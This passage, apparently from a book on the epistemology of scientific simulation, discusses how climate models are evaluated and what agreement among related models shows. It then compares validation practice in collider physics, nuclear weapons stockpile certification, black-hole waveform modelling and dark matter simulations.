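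The researchers also checked runs with no added carbon dioxide. When the southern oceans happened to be warmer, low clouds there tended to expand and hold more water in the older models but hardly responded in the newer ones. A plausible reason is that the newer models have more liquid water and less ice in cold clouds. In the older models, warming could turn more of the ice to liquid, which thickened the clouds and offset some of the warming.

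Virgin (2021) examined the Canadian model, whose sensitivity rose from 3.67 to 5.65 degrees, and found a substantial increase in the effect of clouds on sunlight but little change in forcing. *Correlation Between Cloud Adjustments and Cloud Feedbacks Responsible for Larger Range* relates the wider spread of sensitivities among newer models to a change in how cloud feedback and forcing combine. In the older generation, models with a strong cloud feedback on sunlight tended to have weak forcing, which kept their sensitivities closer together. That pattern had disappeared in the newer generation.

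Zelinka and colleagues traced a change in the models, which is easier than tracing an error. They suggest that the new clouds may be more realistic, so the real climate may be more sensitive than people thought. But they also say that the higher sensitivity might reveal unknown errors in other feedbacks. As in the earlier cloud example, but on a global scale, the old clouds may have been wrong in a way that hid another mistake.

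The results give some support to convergence skepticism, since the models' sensitivities varied more in the later generation than in the earlier one. But two generations are too few to establish a trend, and the models may now differ less in how tropical low cloud cover responds to warming.

### What the difficulty does to trust

Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues sensibly distinguish climate models from the way people use them in large comparisons, and conclude that holism affects this use more than the models themselves. They looked at 280 papers based on the project's fifth phase. Of these, 98 tried to interpret the models' results, and none of the 98 examined the details of the parameterisations. The survey left out papers about only one or two models, so it provides little evidence of what a team knows about its own model. They think teams know a lot, since a team can change a parameter, simplify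 the model or compare a part with finer simulations.

O'Loughlin reaches a similar view. AMIP involved 31 groups whose models differed in dozens of ways, and no outsider could rerun all of them hundreds of times. He recommends that modellers record past errors and how they found them, and predict likely errors before they see a comparison's results. This would help, but the difficulty is technical as well as social. In 1979 the climate scientist Stephen Schneider proposed a "first law of climate modeling", which was to change no more than one thing at a time. A team that followed this law with the kludged cloud model would find that removing the kludge and correcting the brightness each made the fit worse. The team would have to try both changes together, and a real model has too many possible combinations of changes to test them all.

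Tracing an error in a climate model often identifies the process responsible, sometimes the formula, and seldom exactly how much of the error it caused. O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence*, call this knowledge component-level understanding. They accept that it comes in degrees and want developers of neural networks to seek it too.

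People can trust a model without knowing why it succeeds if they can test the whole model on the task they want it for. A weather forecaster needs to know how often the forecasts are right, and can check this without knowing which parts of the model make them right. Holism defeats the claim that the forecasts succeed because, say, the cloud rule is correct, but it doesn't undermine trust based on testing the whole model. Someone who wants a projection for 2100 needs that claim or a similar one, because she has to argue that whatever made the model succeed in the past will still be there in a warmer world. Doubt about why the model succeeded therefore gives her reason to doubt the model itself.

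How much doubt an ad hoc fix should raise about a result depends on what else supports that result. Carrier and Lenhard (2019), in *Climate Models*, propose judging reliability by striking confirmations, by causal arguments that are independent of the model, and by whether the model's causal core is robust. None of these standards requires taking a model completely apart. Physicists can show that carbon dioxide traps heat without relying on any model's cloud rule, so a hidden fix is no reason to doubt that more carbon dioxide will warm the planet, though it is a reason to doubt whether a model that projects 5 degrees of warming is closer to the truth than one that projects 3.

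## What agreement among climate models shows

A planner who doubts one climate model can look at thirty others. If they all project a warmer world, it seems unlikely that they all share the same error. Scientists often reason this way. Lloyd (2015), in *Model robustness as a confirmatory virtue*, cites a survey of six leading climate journals that found 118 articles since 1990 that treat agreement between models as a reason for confidence. Philosophers call a result robust if models with different assumptions agree on it. They have argued since the 1960s about whether such agreement makes the result any more likely to be true.

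### Truth from false models

In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, the biologist Levins (1966) noted that every model of a living population contains artificial assumptions, so a result may come from the biology or from the simplifications. He proposed studying the same problem with several models that simplify it in different ways but share a biological assumption. "Our truth is the intersection of independent lies," he wrote. If the models lead to similar results, they support what he called a "robust theorem", which does not depend much on the details of any one model.

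One of Levins's robust theorems was that species in an uncertain environment evolve to cope with a wide range of conditions. Suppose an insect that specialises in wet conditions leaves 3 offspring in a wet place or year and 0.2 in a dry one, while a generalist leaves 1.2 in either. If every insect spends half its life in wet patches and half in dry ones, the specialist averages 1.6 and does better. But if wet years alternate with dry ones, the specialists shrink to 0.6 times their original number in two years (3 × 0.2), while the generalists grow to 1.44 times theirs (1.2 × 1.2). Levins reached the general result with three models, one with two distinct environments, one with a continuous range of them, and one that included simple genetics.

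Levins contrasted this with the claim that species with a high growth rate have smaller average populations. He could derive the claim from a standard equation, dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K, where x is the population, r its growth rate and K the number that the environment can support. But adding predators that remove a share p of the population per unit of time can reverse the result. The population then settles at K(1 − p/r), which rises with r. If K is 1,000 and p is 0.1, it settles at 500 when r is 0.2 and at 800 when r is 0.5. Levins concluded that nobody could assert the original claim as a biological fact.

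The philosopher William Wimsatt extended the idea to measurements and experiments. In a famous case from the early twentieth century, Jean Perrin used thirteen independent methods to estimate Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance. The methods had such different sources of error that it would have been a strange coincidence if they had all arrived at the same wrong number.

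In 1993 Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected that scientists can find agreement among models without looking at any data. If scientists knew that one of the models was true, they could trust any result common to all of them. But Levins had called his models lies, and false models can agree on a false result, especially if they share a false assumption. Levins replied that he had always meant both the shared and the varied assumptions to be supported by observations. Lloyd points out that the two sides were partly addressing different questions. Orzack and Sober were asking whether agreement shows that a prediction is true, while Levins was more interested in the evidence for what the models have in common.

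### Two kinds of ensemble

In the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), climate centres run the same experiments with their own models. They might simulate the climate since 1850, or the rest of this century under a given course of emissions. The models form a multi-model ensemble, a set of different models run on the same task so that scientists can compare their results. A similar project now compares learned climate models.

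Scientists can also make an ensemble by varying the parameters of a single model, for example by running it with its cloud threshold at 70, 75, 80, 85 and 90 per cent humidity. They know exactly how the versions differ, and can cover the plausible values systematically. But every version uses the same equations. If real cloud cover also depends on something that the formula leaves out, such as the number of particles in the air, no choice of threshold will correct the omission.

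The models in CMIP may use different cloud formulas, so comparing them can reveal errors that varying one model's threshold would miss. However, each centre contributes whatever model it has, and nobody chose the models to cover the range of plausible formulas. Climate scientists therefore call the collection an "ensemble of opportunity". Thirty models might all use versions of the same three formulas and leave a better one untried.

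### Shared ancestry and shared errors

Many of the models are also related. Centres borrow code from one another, build new models out of old ones and hire one another's scientists. In 2011 the climate scientists David Masson and Reto Knutti tried to reconstruct these relationships from the models' output alone. They measured how similar the models' simulated patterns of temperature and rainfall were, then used those similarities to arrange the models in a family tree. Models from the same centre tended to end up close together, as did successive versions of one model and models that used versions of the same atmosphere component. An ensemble made by varying one model's parameters formed its own group, separate from models with a different structure.

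Knutti, Masson and Andrew Gettelman repeated the exercise in 2013 with the next generation of CMIP models. These matched observations better than the older ones, but most were still closely tied to their predecessors, and some shared ideas and code with other models. The family tree based on their output largely matched what was already known of the models' history. Similar output alone would not have proved common ancestry, because two good models will resemble each other if both resemble the Earth.

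Relatedness matters because related models are likely to make related errors. Suppose that the errors of n models all have the same typical size and that r is the correlation between any two of them. Averaging the models then improves the estimate only as much as averaging this many independent models would:

effective number = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

Thirty models whose errors have a correlation of r = 0.4 count as 30/12.6, or about 2.4, independent models. Adding more hardly helps, since the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, which is 2.5. The same formula applies to any group of estimates with correlated errors, including answers from language models trained on much the same text.

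Each model's error can be split into a part that all the models share and a part of its own. If the typical error is 1 degree and r is 0.4, the shared part accounts for 40 per cent of the average squared error. Averaging thirty models cancels most of the separate parts but leaves the shared part unchanged, so the typical error falls only to 0.65 degrees, compared with 0.18 if the errors were independent.

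The shared part also makes the models look more reliable than they are. The models differ only because of their separate parts, so their projections scatter around their average by about 0.77 degrees. Someone who treated the projections as independent estimates would divide this by the square root of 30 and conclude that the average was accurate to about 0.14 degrees, when the true figure is more than four times as large.

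Nobody can measure r for projections of 2100, because the models' errors about 2100 are still unknown. Scientists can measure how errors in simulating today's climate are correlated, but errors about the future may not follow the same pattern. The figure of 2.4 is therefore only an illustration, but it shows that a count of agreeing models means little without some idea of how the models are related.

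### Whether agreement supports a prediction

Wendy Parker's *When Climate Models Agree* (2011) asks when agreement among models about the future would justify more confidence in their predictions. Gluck (2023), in *Robustness of Climate Models*, summarises the arguments she examined. One is that an ensemble probably includes at least one model that is adequate for the question. If it does, a unanimous answer must be right, because the adequate model gives that answer too. But climate scientists do not know how far the range of plausible models extends, so they cannot show that an ensemble covers it.

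Another argument uses Condorcet's jury theorem, by which a large group can be very reliable even if its members are not. If each juror has a 60 per cent chance of being right and they judge independently, a majority of 11 jurors will be right about 75 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent. But climate models with common ancestors are not independent, and it is hard to know whether each is more likely than not to be right about a climate nobody has seen. A third argument treats the models as a random sample of all the models that scientists might have built, but they were plainly not chosen at random.

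Parker concluded that none of these arguments works for today's climate models. When the models agree on an interesting claim about the future, scientists cannot infer from the agreement alone that the claim is likely to be true, or even that they should be significantly more confident of it. She did not doubt that the world will get warmer, but thought this expectation had other support.

Dethier, in *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling*, argues that Parker and others misidentify the problem, because agreement can support a claim even if the models are closely related. Suppose a model has a 90 per cent chance of giving a climate sensitivity between 1.5 and 4.5 degrees if the true value lies in that range, and a 60 per cent chance if it does not. One such result multiplies the odds that the true value is in the range by 1.5. Ten independent results would multiply them by about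 58, and ten copies of the same model by only 1.5. Agreement would lower the odds only if the models were worse than a coin toss or if their similarities were of a very unfavourable kind, and Dethier sees no good reason to think either is true.

This is correct, but it only partly answers Parker. If ten models are copies of one another, all the support comes from the first, and people who appeal to agreement usually want to know how much the other nine add.

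Dethier also argues, more usefully, that scientists cannot use agreement among models to choose between claims that might both be true. If every model gives a sensitivity between 2 and 4.5 degrees, the models agree that it lies between 1.5 and 4.5, but they also agree that it lies between 2 and 5. Climate scientists already accept that more carbon dioxide will warm the planet, and most of their current questions are about which range to believe. For that, they need to know how the models' results are distributed and how far to trust each model, which agreement alone does not show.

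### A shared cause

Elisabeth Lloyd defends a different use of agreement, closer to what Levins had in mind. In *Confirmation and Robustness of Climate Models* (2010), she discusses 14 models that together produced 58 simulations of the twentieth century. All the models showed warming late in the century. They also share what she later called a causal core, the equations that describe how greenhouse gases absorb and emit energy. Laboratory experiments support this core independently of any climate model.

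Evidence can also support the parts in which the models differ. For example, instruments on land, at sea and on satellites have confirmed that the models' values for water vapour are in the right range. Lloyd argues that each model's success then tests the same core in a different setting. If the core keeps producing the observed warming however the models represent clouds and oceans, scientists have more reason to believe that greenhouse gases caused the warming. Orzack and Sober's objection that nobody looked at any data does not apply to this argument, because it relies on varied evidence.

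The variety of the evidence depends on the tests. Matching past warming is a weak test, because modellers know the answer in advance and models with different sensitivities can match it with different amounts of aerosol cooling. Lloyd gives a better example, a 2003 study by Ben Santer and colleagues of the tropopause, the boundary between the lower atmosphere and the stratosphere. They found that a simulation with greenhouse gases, aerosols and other influences matched the observed change in its height, while one with natural influences alone did not. Modellers had not used the height of the tropopause to develop the models, so tuning could not explain the match.

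Gluck argues that Parker and Lloyd are answering different questions, Parker's about the models' predictions and Lloyd's mainly about their explanations. He illustrates the difference with an election. Suppose several models predict that candidate A will win. If they all rely on the state of the economy and only weight it slightly differently, their agreement is weak evidence that A will win. It is stronger evidence if one relies on the economy, another on the candidates' popularity and another on their policies. But someone who wants a model for the next election needs to know which of these factors decides votes, and incompatible explanations don't help with that, even if all the models predicted the winner correctly.

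Lloyd's argument seems sound for the claim that greenhouse gases warm the planet, but it gives much less support to estimates of how much. All the models in the latest completed round of CMIP have the same causal core, yet their sensitivities range from 1.8 to 5.6 degrees. The differences come mostly from how the models represent clouds, which is outside the core and has much weaker independent support.

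### Ruling out other explanations

Eric Winsberg takes a third approach, which judges each new model by what it rules out. He adapts it from the philosopher Jonah Schupbach, who illustrates it with Brownian motion. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. One explanation was that the pollen had a sexual drive, and another, which Albert Einstein later proposed, was that water molecules were hitting the grains. Seeing specks of inorganic matter jiggle helped to decide between these explanations in a way that watching more pollen would not have, because inorganic matter has no sexual drive.

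Winsberg (2018) holds in *Rebooting Robustness in Climate Science* that several lines of evidence together strengthen the case for a hypothesis when each one rules out a plausible alternative explanation. Suppose a model gives a climate sensitivity above 2 degrees. The real sensitivity may be that high, but the model's coarse grid could also have produced the result. If the result stays above 2 degrees after modellers halve the grid spacing twice, the grid becomes an unlikely explanation. The cloud formula could still be responsible, so they try a different one.

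This is a better guide than counting models. Adding a thirty-first model with a familiar cloud formula rules out almost nothing, however closely its results agree with the rest, but adding one that differs only in the part under suspicion may rule out a good deal.

Harris (2025) argues in *Robustness Reexamined* that the test does not carry over to models as easily as Winsberg thinks. Moving molecules explain why the pollen jiggled, but the real climate's sensitivity cannot by itself explain a number a computer produced. The explanation also requires that the models be adequate for finding the sensitivity, and not by luck. Harris then considers two models with incompatible cloud formulas. If the difference matters, at most one model can be adequate without luck, so the adequacy of both cannot explain why they agree. If the difference does not matter, the models were bound to agree, and running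 the second one rules nothing out. She adds that not knowing whether the difference matters doesn't help a scientist, because one of the two cases must still hold.

The last step seems too quick. Before running the second model, this scientist thinks that both models may be adequate, but also that the first result may have come from its model's cloud formula. She expects the models to agree in the first case and differ in the second, so agreement gives her some evidence for the first. Harris is right, however, that this reasoning only works for someone who already has grounds to think that the models might be adequate. Agreement among existing models, however many there are, also cannot rule out an error they all share, so scientists need evidence from outside the ensemble to do that.

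### The models that warmed too fast

For decades, scientists had mostly put climate sensitivity between 1.5 and 4.5 degrees. Of the 27 new models from the sixth phase of CMIP that Zelinka and colleagues examined, ten were above 4.5. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* explains why this created a dilemma. The high-sensitivity models came from respected centres, represented physical processes in sophisticated ways and did well on many standard tests. Under the usual practice of "model democracy", which weights every model equally, scientists would have had to raise their estimates of future warming substantially.

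They looked for other evidence instead, some of it in recent temperatures. Aerosol cooling has changed relatively little since about 1980, so it cannot mask a model's overly strong response to greenhouse gases as easily as it can over the whole century. In 2020 Katarzyna Tokarska and colleagues compared the models with observed warming since 1981 and found that many high-sensitivity models had warmed too fast.

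The distant past provided another check. Jiang Zhu and colleagues used CESM2, an American model with a sensitivity above 5 degrees, to simulate the early Eocene, a hot period about 50 million years ago. The simulated climate was much hotter than fossils and chemical traces in rocks suggest. CESM2 also made the last ice age far too cold. Modellers had not tuned it to either period, and a model that is too sensitive should make hot periods too hot and cold periods too cold.

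In its 2021 report, the IPCC based its range for climate sensitivity on several lines of evidence rather than on the spread of the models. These were what scientists know about clouds and other feedbacks, the warming since the nineteenth century, ancient climates, and relationships across models between something observable today and future warming. The report gave a best estimate of 3 degrees, a likely range of 2.5 to 4 and a very likely range of 2 to 5. Several of the new models were outside the very likely range.

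Findings that are not decisive alone can be strong evidence together if their errors are independent, as with several weak tests of a single model. The errors in these findings are more likely to be independent than those of thirty related models, because a mistake in dating fossils is unrelated to a mistake in measuring clouds from a satellite. They are not fully independent, since scientists also use climate models to interpret some of the other evidence.

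The high-sensitivity models could still be right, since the IPCC left some probability that sensitivity is above 5 degrees. Even if they are wrong, their new treatment of clouds may be an improvement that exposed an older error.

### Giving models unequal votes

If some models are near copies and others fit the evidence badly, it seems natural to give them less weight. A method that Knutti and colleagues developed does both. Each model's weight is proportional to

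exp(−D²/a²) / (1 + the sum of exp(−S²/b²) over all the other models)

Here D measures how far the model is from observations, and S how far it is from each of the other models. The numbers a and b set how severely the method penalises poor fit and close resemblance, respectively. A model with one exact duplicate has a denominator of 2, so each of the pair gets half the weight it would have alone.

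Suppose that models A and B are twins that project 5 degrees of warming, and model C is unlike either and projects 3.

| | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C | Average projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 33% | 33% | 33% | 4.3 degrees |
| Allowing for resemblance | 25% | 25% | 50% | 4.0 degrees |
| Also allowing for fit, if D = a for the twins and 0 for C | 13% | 13% | 73% | 3.5 degrees |

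In 2020 Lukas Brunner and colleagues applied a version of this method to 33 of the new CMIP models. Under a very high emissions scenario, it lowered the average projected warming from around 2000 to the end of the century from 4.1 degrees to 3.7.

The results depend on choices that the formula leaves open, such as which observations to use. That choice matters because a model that simulates today's rainfall well may still get the climate's response to carbon dioxide wrong. If a centre tuned its model to past warming, giving the model credit for matching that warming rewards the tuning. Penalizing models for resembling one another can also be a mistake, since they may have become more alike by getting closer to the truth.

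Scientists can test a weighting method by pretending one of the models is the real world. They weight the other models by how well each matches its simulated past, then check whether the weighted average predicts its simulated future better than a plain average does. They repeat this with each model in turn. The test can expose a method that understates uncertainty, but it cannot reveal an error that all the models share, because the pretend world has the same error.

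No weighting method has become standard. For its main projections of global temperature in 2021, the IPCC combined model results with observed past warming and its own estimate of climate sensitivity, which it had not done in earlier reports. Researchers who study local effects often lack the means to do the same, and many still weight all models equally. In 2022 Zeke Hausfather and other climate scientists warned that equal weighting could exaggerate the effects of climate change. They suggested leaving out models whose warming falls outside the IPCC's likely range, or studying the effects of a given amount of warming, such as 2 degrees, regardless of when it occurs.

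A model that warms too fast can still be useful for the second kind of question, because it may reach 2 degrees too early but simulate rainfall at 2 degrees reasonably well. The method works less well for sea level, which depends on how long the world has been warm as well as how warm it is, because oceans and ice sheets take centuries to respond fully.

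## How physicists came to trust codes for weapons, colliders and the cosmos

Climate modellers can compare their models with a well-observed planet, although they cannot test a projection for 2100. Physicists in other fields also rely on codes that nobody can follow step by step, and they differ greatly in what they can check. Experimenters at a particle collider can compare a simulation with millions of new collisions. Nuclear weapons scientists have old tests but no new ones. Astronomers who study merging black holes have only the signal that their codes help them interpret. Cosmologists sometimes cannot tell whether a result comes from their theory or from their program.

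### Colliders

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), near Geneva, smashes protons together, and physicists simulate the collisions in two stages. An event generator uses theory and random numbers to simulate the particles a collision might produce. A detector simulation then follows those particles through the layers of the detector and computes the signals they would leave. Physicists analyse the simulated signals the same way as the real ones and compare the results.

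*Validation of the Simulation of Collision Events at the LHC* (2018) argues that this is manageable because the simulation splits into many simple models, and physicists can test each one on a process other than the one they are studying. For example, they know the mass of the Z boson very precisely from an earlier collider. Some Z bosons decay into two electrons, and physicists can calculate the mass from the electrons' energies. If the simulated mass is too low, the simulation probably gets electron energies wrong, and physicists can correct it for electrons from any source. They know much less about jets, the sprays of particles that quarks and gluons turn into. The uncertainty from the simulation and the detector is therefore only about 0.1 per cent for some processes and much larger for others.

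Physicists can test a collider simulation in parts more easily than climate modellers can test a climate model, whose parts keep changing one another's behaviour. In a collider, an electron of a given energy leaves much the same trace whatever produced it, and nothing in the detector can affect a collision that has already happened. Errors in one stage of the simulation are therefore much less likely than in a climate model to hide errors in another, although this argument works only if the list of parts is complete.

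Experimenters also check the whole chain in control regions, which are parts of the data where the new particle they are looking for should hardly ever appear. Suppose a simulation predicts 20,000 ordinary events in a control region and the detector records 22,000. The physicists then multiply the simulation's predictions by 1.1. If it predicted 50 ordinary events in the region where the new particle should appear, they now expect 55. Suppose they find 100, an excess of 45. Chance alone would typically shift the count by about 7 (the square root of 55), so the excess is about six times the expected scatter. Particle physicists usually claim a discovery at five times.

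But the factor of 1.1 may not be quite right for the other region. If it could be wrong by 10 per cent there, the typical error grows from 7.4 to 9.2 events and the excess falls just below the standard for a discovery. Physicists who use a control region still have to assume that the simulation is wrong by the same factor in two similar regions, but this is a smaller assumption than that it predicts the number of ordinary events correctly.

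Tuning a simulation might also hide a real discovery. According to CERN's page *High Energy Physics simulations*, if no setting of an event generator can reproduce the data, physicists conclude that the generator may lack something the accepted theory already implies or, much more rarely, that the theory itself may be wrong. They can detect either problem only if they have not tuned the generator to the events in question, which is a good reason to tune it on familiar processes.

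Physicists can also check a result by using simulated data in different ways. The philosopher Florian Boge describes two methods in *Tune In and Find Out*, an essay for the British Society for the Philosophy of Science. In the template method, physicists simulate the data for a range of values of some quantity, such as a particle's mass, and see which simulated histogram looks most like the real one. In the matrix element method, they calculate as much as possible directly from theory and use a formula for the detector's response. Boge thinks agreement between such methods gives a stronger reason to trust the result, because they rule out different ways in which it could be an artefact. This is fair, but he notes that physicists usually set the numbers in the detector formula with simulated data too, so the methods could still share an error.

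Philosophers have used the LHC to revisit whether a simulation is as good as an experiment. Massimi and Bhimji (2015), in *Computer simulations and experiments*, use the discovery of the Higgs boson to answer critics who say simulations cannot causally interact with their targets. *Trustworthy simulations and their epistemic hierarchy* (2021) sets out seven requirements that a simulation must meet before it can stand in for an experiment, but denies that even a simulation that meets them has the same standing as a measurement. Physicists' practice seems to support this denial. *Validation of the Simulation of Collision Events at the LHC* points out that when a simulation and the data disagree, physicists adjust the simulation to the data and never the reverse.

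### Nuclear weapons

The United States last tested a nuclear weapon in 1992. Since then, its weapons laboratories have had to judge, without setting one off, whether ageing weapons still work. According to the National Research Council, the directors of the three laboratories write to the Secretary of Energy every year to say whether they think testing needs to resume. They base their judgement on simulations, records of old tests, and experiments on materials and components that involve no nuclear explosion.

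These checks leave larger gaps than those at a collider. *Nuclear Weapons* (2006), a review by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, explains that some conditions in a nuclear explosion cannot be reproduced without one. The old tests mostly measured broad results, such as the total energy released, and few were designed to reveal uncertainties about a particular part. The codes also contain four adjustable numbers, or "knobs", in place of physics that scientists do not understand in detail. They set the knobs to match the old tests, so a good match has the same weakness as a tuned climate model's match to past warming.

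In 2001 the laboratories began to develop a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties. *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)* (Eardley, Abarbanel et al., 2005), a review by the JASON group of independent scientists, explains it with a petrol engine. The fuel ignites only above a certain spark energy, and beyond that a stronger spark makes almost no difference. Engineers therefore do not need to predict the spark's exact energy, as long as they can show that it is high enough.

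Suppose the spark's energy is estimated at 50 units and the fuel is estimated to need 30, so the margin is 20. The spark might be up to 5 units weaker than estimated and the fuel might need up to 3 units more, so the uncertainty is 8, and the ratio of margin to uncertainty is 20/8 = 2.5. Even in the worst case, the spark would supply 45 units and the fuel would need 33.

How safe a ratio of 2.5 is depends on what the 8 means. If the errors can never add up to more than 8, the engine will always start. If 8 is one standard deviation of a bell curve, the engine will fail about once in 160 attempts. If 8 is instead the half-width of a Lorentzian curve, on which very large errors are much more common, it will fail about once in eight. There are too few old tests to show which curve is right, so scientists estimate it from simulations and expert judgement, according to Eardley and colleagues.

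When these reviews appeared, there was still no agreed way to calculate the margin, the uncertainty or their ratio. Eardley and colleagues subtract the uncertainty before stating the margin, which gives this engine a margin of 12 and a ratio of 1.5. Someone who thought the two errors were independent could combine them as the square root of 5² + 3², or 5.8, and get a ratio of 3.4. GAO found that the two laboratories that design the nuclear parts were calculating and combining uncertainties differently. Their joint 2003 paper required the margin to exceed the uncertainty "significantly" but did not define the word. One laboratory preferred not to state a single ratio, partly because its customers might think the method more formal than it was.

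In 2009 the National Research Council's *Use of the QMU Methodology* called the framework sound and valuable, but it found serious gaps in the uncertainty estimates. The laboratories mostly varied the inputs to their codes and recorded how much the outputs changed. In practice they did not estimate the errors from a coarse grid and lumped them together with errors in the physics, so they could blame the wrong source when a simulation was inaccurate. They also had not identified all the points at which a weapon might fail, and a ratio cannot account for a failure that nobody has identified.

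The council also compares two stockpiles that both seem 90 per cent reliable. In the first, small differences in manufacture cause one device in ten to fail, so using two devices raises the chance that at least one works to 99 per cent. In the second, the devices are all alike, and scientists are 90 per cent sure of the physics that makes them work. A second device doesn't help, because either both work or neither does. Similarly, using thirty climate models gives little protection against a mistake about clouds that they all share.

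The codes cannot settle these matters alone, so much depends on the experts. Eardley and colleagues suggest measuring the experts' reliability by how often a test surprised them. They estimate from informal conversations that about 24 of nearly 1,200 American tests did, or 2 per cent. They think this probably overstates the risk for current weapons, which scientists have studied more carefully than earlier ones. But the experts who made those predictions soon learned whether they were right, and their successors may never have had a prediction tested. Some senior designers told the reviewers that younger colleagues were already turning towards simulations and away from understanding the test data.

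The method is most convincing for a weapon that differs little from one that worked. The National Research Council concluded that scientists could in principle certify an untested design if it was "close" enough to tested ones, and asked the laboratories to find ways to measure closeness. Old tests can partly replace new ones when the design has hardly changed, and a large margin makes up for some of the code's errors. Engineers can also enlarge the margin by changing the device, which is often easier than improving the code, but nobody can redesign the climate to keep it further from a threshold.

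### Merging black holes

On 14 September 2015, the detectors of the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-wave Observatory (LIGO) recorded a ripple in space, buried in noise, from two black holes that had spiralled together and merged. Physicists find such signals most effectively by comparing the data with a library of about 250,000 predicted waveforms, and they then use similar predictions to work out the masses and spins of the black holes. Elder (2023), in *Black Hole Coalescence*, examines why they trust these predictions when nobody has an exact solution of Einstein's equations for two merging black holes.

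While the black holes are far apart and fairly slow, physicists can start from Newton's laws and add corrections. This approximation fails near the merger, where only numerical relativity, the simulation of Einstein's full equations, is accurate enough. The first stable simulations of a merger appeared in 2005. Full simulations are too slow to produce every waveform in the library, so physicists use them to tune faster models and have never compared most of the library's waveforms with a full simulation.

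Physicists check the simulations themselves by refining the grid, comparing the early part of each run with the approximation, and comparing codes written by different groups. One of the first successful codes cut the inside of each black hole out of the grid, since nothing in there can affect the outside. Two others kept the inside and used coordinates that kept it from disrupting the calculation. The three codes' predictions for the final burst of waves agreed very well. After the 2015 detection, two groups simulated the event with codes that shared no routines and used different methods to set up the black holes, move them forward in time and extract the waves. The main parts of their predicted signals agreed to better than 99.9 per cent.

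Elder notes that physicists hardly dispute this use of agreement, although it is controversial in climate science, and leaves it to others to compare the two fields. One likely reason for the difference is that Einstein's equations fully specify the problem of two black holes in empty space, whereas climate models need added rules for processes such as clouds. The black hole codes therefore have a single right answer to agree on, and two programs that share no routines are unlikely to make the same error. Climate models solve different equations from one another, so their agreement cannot show that any of them has solved the right ones.

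Agreement between codes also can't show that Einstein's equations hold in a merger, where gravity is far stronger and changes far faster than in earlier tests. If the equations don't hold there, both codes will be wrong. Physicists can't check the predicted waves against black holes of known mass, because they infer the masses by assuming that the predictions are right. The black holes give off no light that would allow a second measurement, and nobody can produce a merger to calibrate the detectors.

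LIGO's scientists partly deal with this circularity by looking for inconsistencies. In one test, they subtract the best-fitting predicted wave from the data and check whether anything other than ordinary noise remains. In another, they estimate the masses and spins of the two merging black holes from the early part of the signal alone, calculate the mass and spin of the black hole they should form, and compare these with estimates from the late part. A clear disagreement, such as a final mass of 62 Suns from the early part and 75 from the late part, would mean something was wrong with the predictions. The 2015 signal passed both tests.

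Elder stresses that such a test can miss an error whose effects match those of a different set of black holes. Similarly, an observer who forgets that air also cools the heated rod will attribute all the cooling to conduction and overestimate α by a quarter. She will still get the same value from the first five minutes as from the last five, and her curve will fit perfectly.

LIGO's comparison of the early and late parts of the signal is a better test than hers, because the two parts come from different conditions. Observations of pulsars orbiting other stars have already confirmed Einstein's theory for conditions like those early in the signal, so a failure of the theory should appear mainly in the late part. Comparing codes can therefore replace an exact solution, but it only partly replaces an independent look at the black holes. Consistency tests leave fewer ways for the predictions to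 be wrong without anyone noticing.

### Dark matter

Cosmologists think most of the matter in the universe is dark matter, which nobody has seen directly but which affects ordinary matter through gravity. *Validating the Universe in a Box* (2020) describes how, in the standard theory, slightly denser patches of the early universe attracted more dark matter and grew into clumps, or haloes, in which galaxies formed. Only simulations can show in detail what the theory predicts for a halo, but these predictions have changed with the simulations. Before 1998, simulated haloes contained too few small haloes to match observations. Later ones contained far too many, with thousands around a galaxy like ours, while astronomers had found only 59 small satellite galaxies around the Milky Way.

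Cosmologists decide which features of a simulation to believe by varying its numerical settings and keeping the results that stay the same. In *On Robustness in Cosmological Simulations* (2020), Gueguen argues that this test is not enough.

A simulation cannot follow every particle of dark matter, so it uses a limited number of very heavy bodies. When two of these come close together, the force between them can become unrealistically large. Programmers prevent this by weakening gravity below a certain distance, called the softening length. In 2018 Frank van den Bosch and Go Ogiya tested how these choices affect a small halo that orbits a large one. They simulated one small halo on a circular orbit, so that only the pull of the large halo and the numerical settings could destroy it.

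When van den Bosch and Ogiya tied the softening length to the number of bodies by the rule most cosmologists used, the small halo disappeared within five to eight billion years. Adding more bodies and shortening the softening length to match hardly changed the average result, so by the usual standard it had converged. But with ten million bodies and a much shorter softening length, the results converged on a different answer, in which a large part of the halo survived for more than 13 billion years. They concluded that most, and perhaps all, of the destruction of small haloes in such simulations was a numerical artifact.

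A wrong answer can look stable. In an invented example, 60 per cent of a halo should survive, but the program also destroys a share equal to 50 per cent times the ratio of the softening length to the spacing between bodies.

| Spacing | Softening length | Share that survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% |
| ½ | ½ | 10% |
| ¼ | ¼ | 10% |
| ¼ | 1/16 | 47.5% |

Someone who always reduced the two settings together would get 10 per cent every time and have no reason to suspect an error. Gueguen holds that convergence alone gives equally good reasons to believe either of van den Bosch and Ogiya's results. This seems right if convergence means only that an answer stopped changing. A stricter test that varied each setting separately would have revealed the conflict, but choosing between the answers would still require an argument about what softening does to a halo.

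Her other example is harder to deal with. Simulated haloes have a cusp, meaning that their density rises steeply towards the centre, but observations of many small galaxies suggest a flatter core. In 2017 Anton Baushev and colleagues simulated an isolated halo that should not have changed. Each body should have kept the same energy and angular momentum, but both varied considerably because the heavy bodies were deflecting one another, which particles of dark matter should not do. The cusp nevertheless stayed in place, because the bodies that drifted outwards almost exactly balanced those that drifted inwards. The error helped to keep the cusp stable, so the stability was not evidence that the cusp was real.

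Baushev's group discovered this by checking quantities that must stay constant according to theory, rather than the density that everyone wanted to know. Such a check works even when nobody knows the correct density. Observations could not have replaced it, because a difference between a simulated halo and a real one may come from either the theory or the program. If cosmologists adjust the program until the halos match, they may hide a failure of the theory.

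Gueguen recommends more "crucial simulations" like these two, in which researchers simplify a problem until a physical explanation and a numerical one predict different results. *Validating the Universe in a Box* also argues that agreement among varied simulations is not enough, and recommends isolating possible sources of error and eliminating them one at a time. This is probably the best substitute cosmologists have for a direct test, but they must first suspect a particular fault. Simulating a single halo on a circular orbit also leaves out the collisions and close passes that a real halo undergoes, so it can show that a program destroys haloes artificially, but not how many of the haloes missing from a full simulation should have survived.

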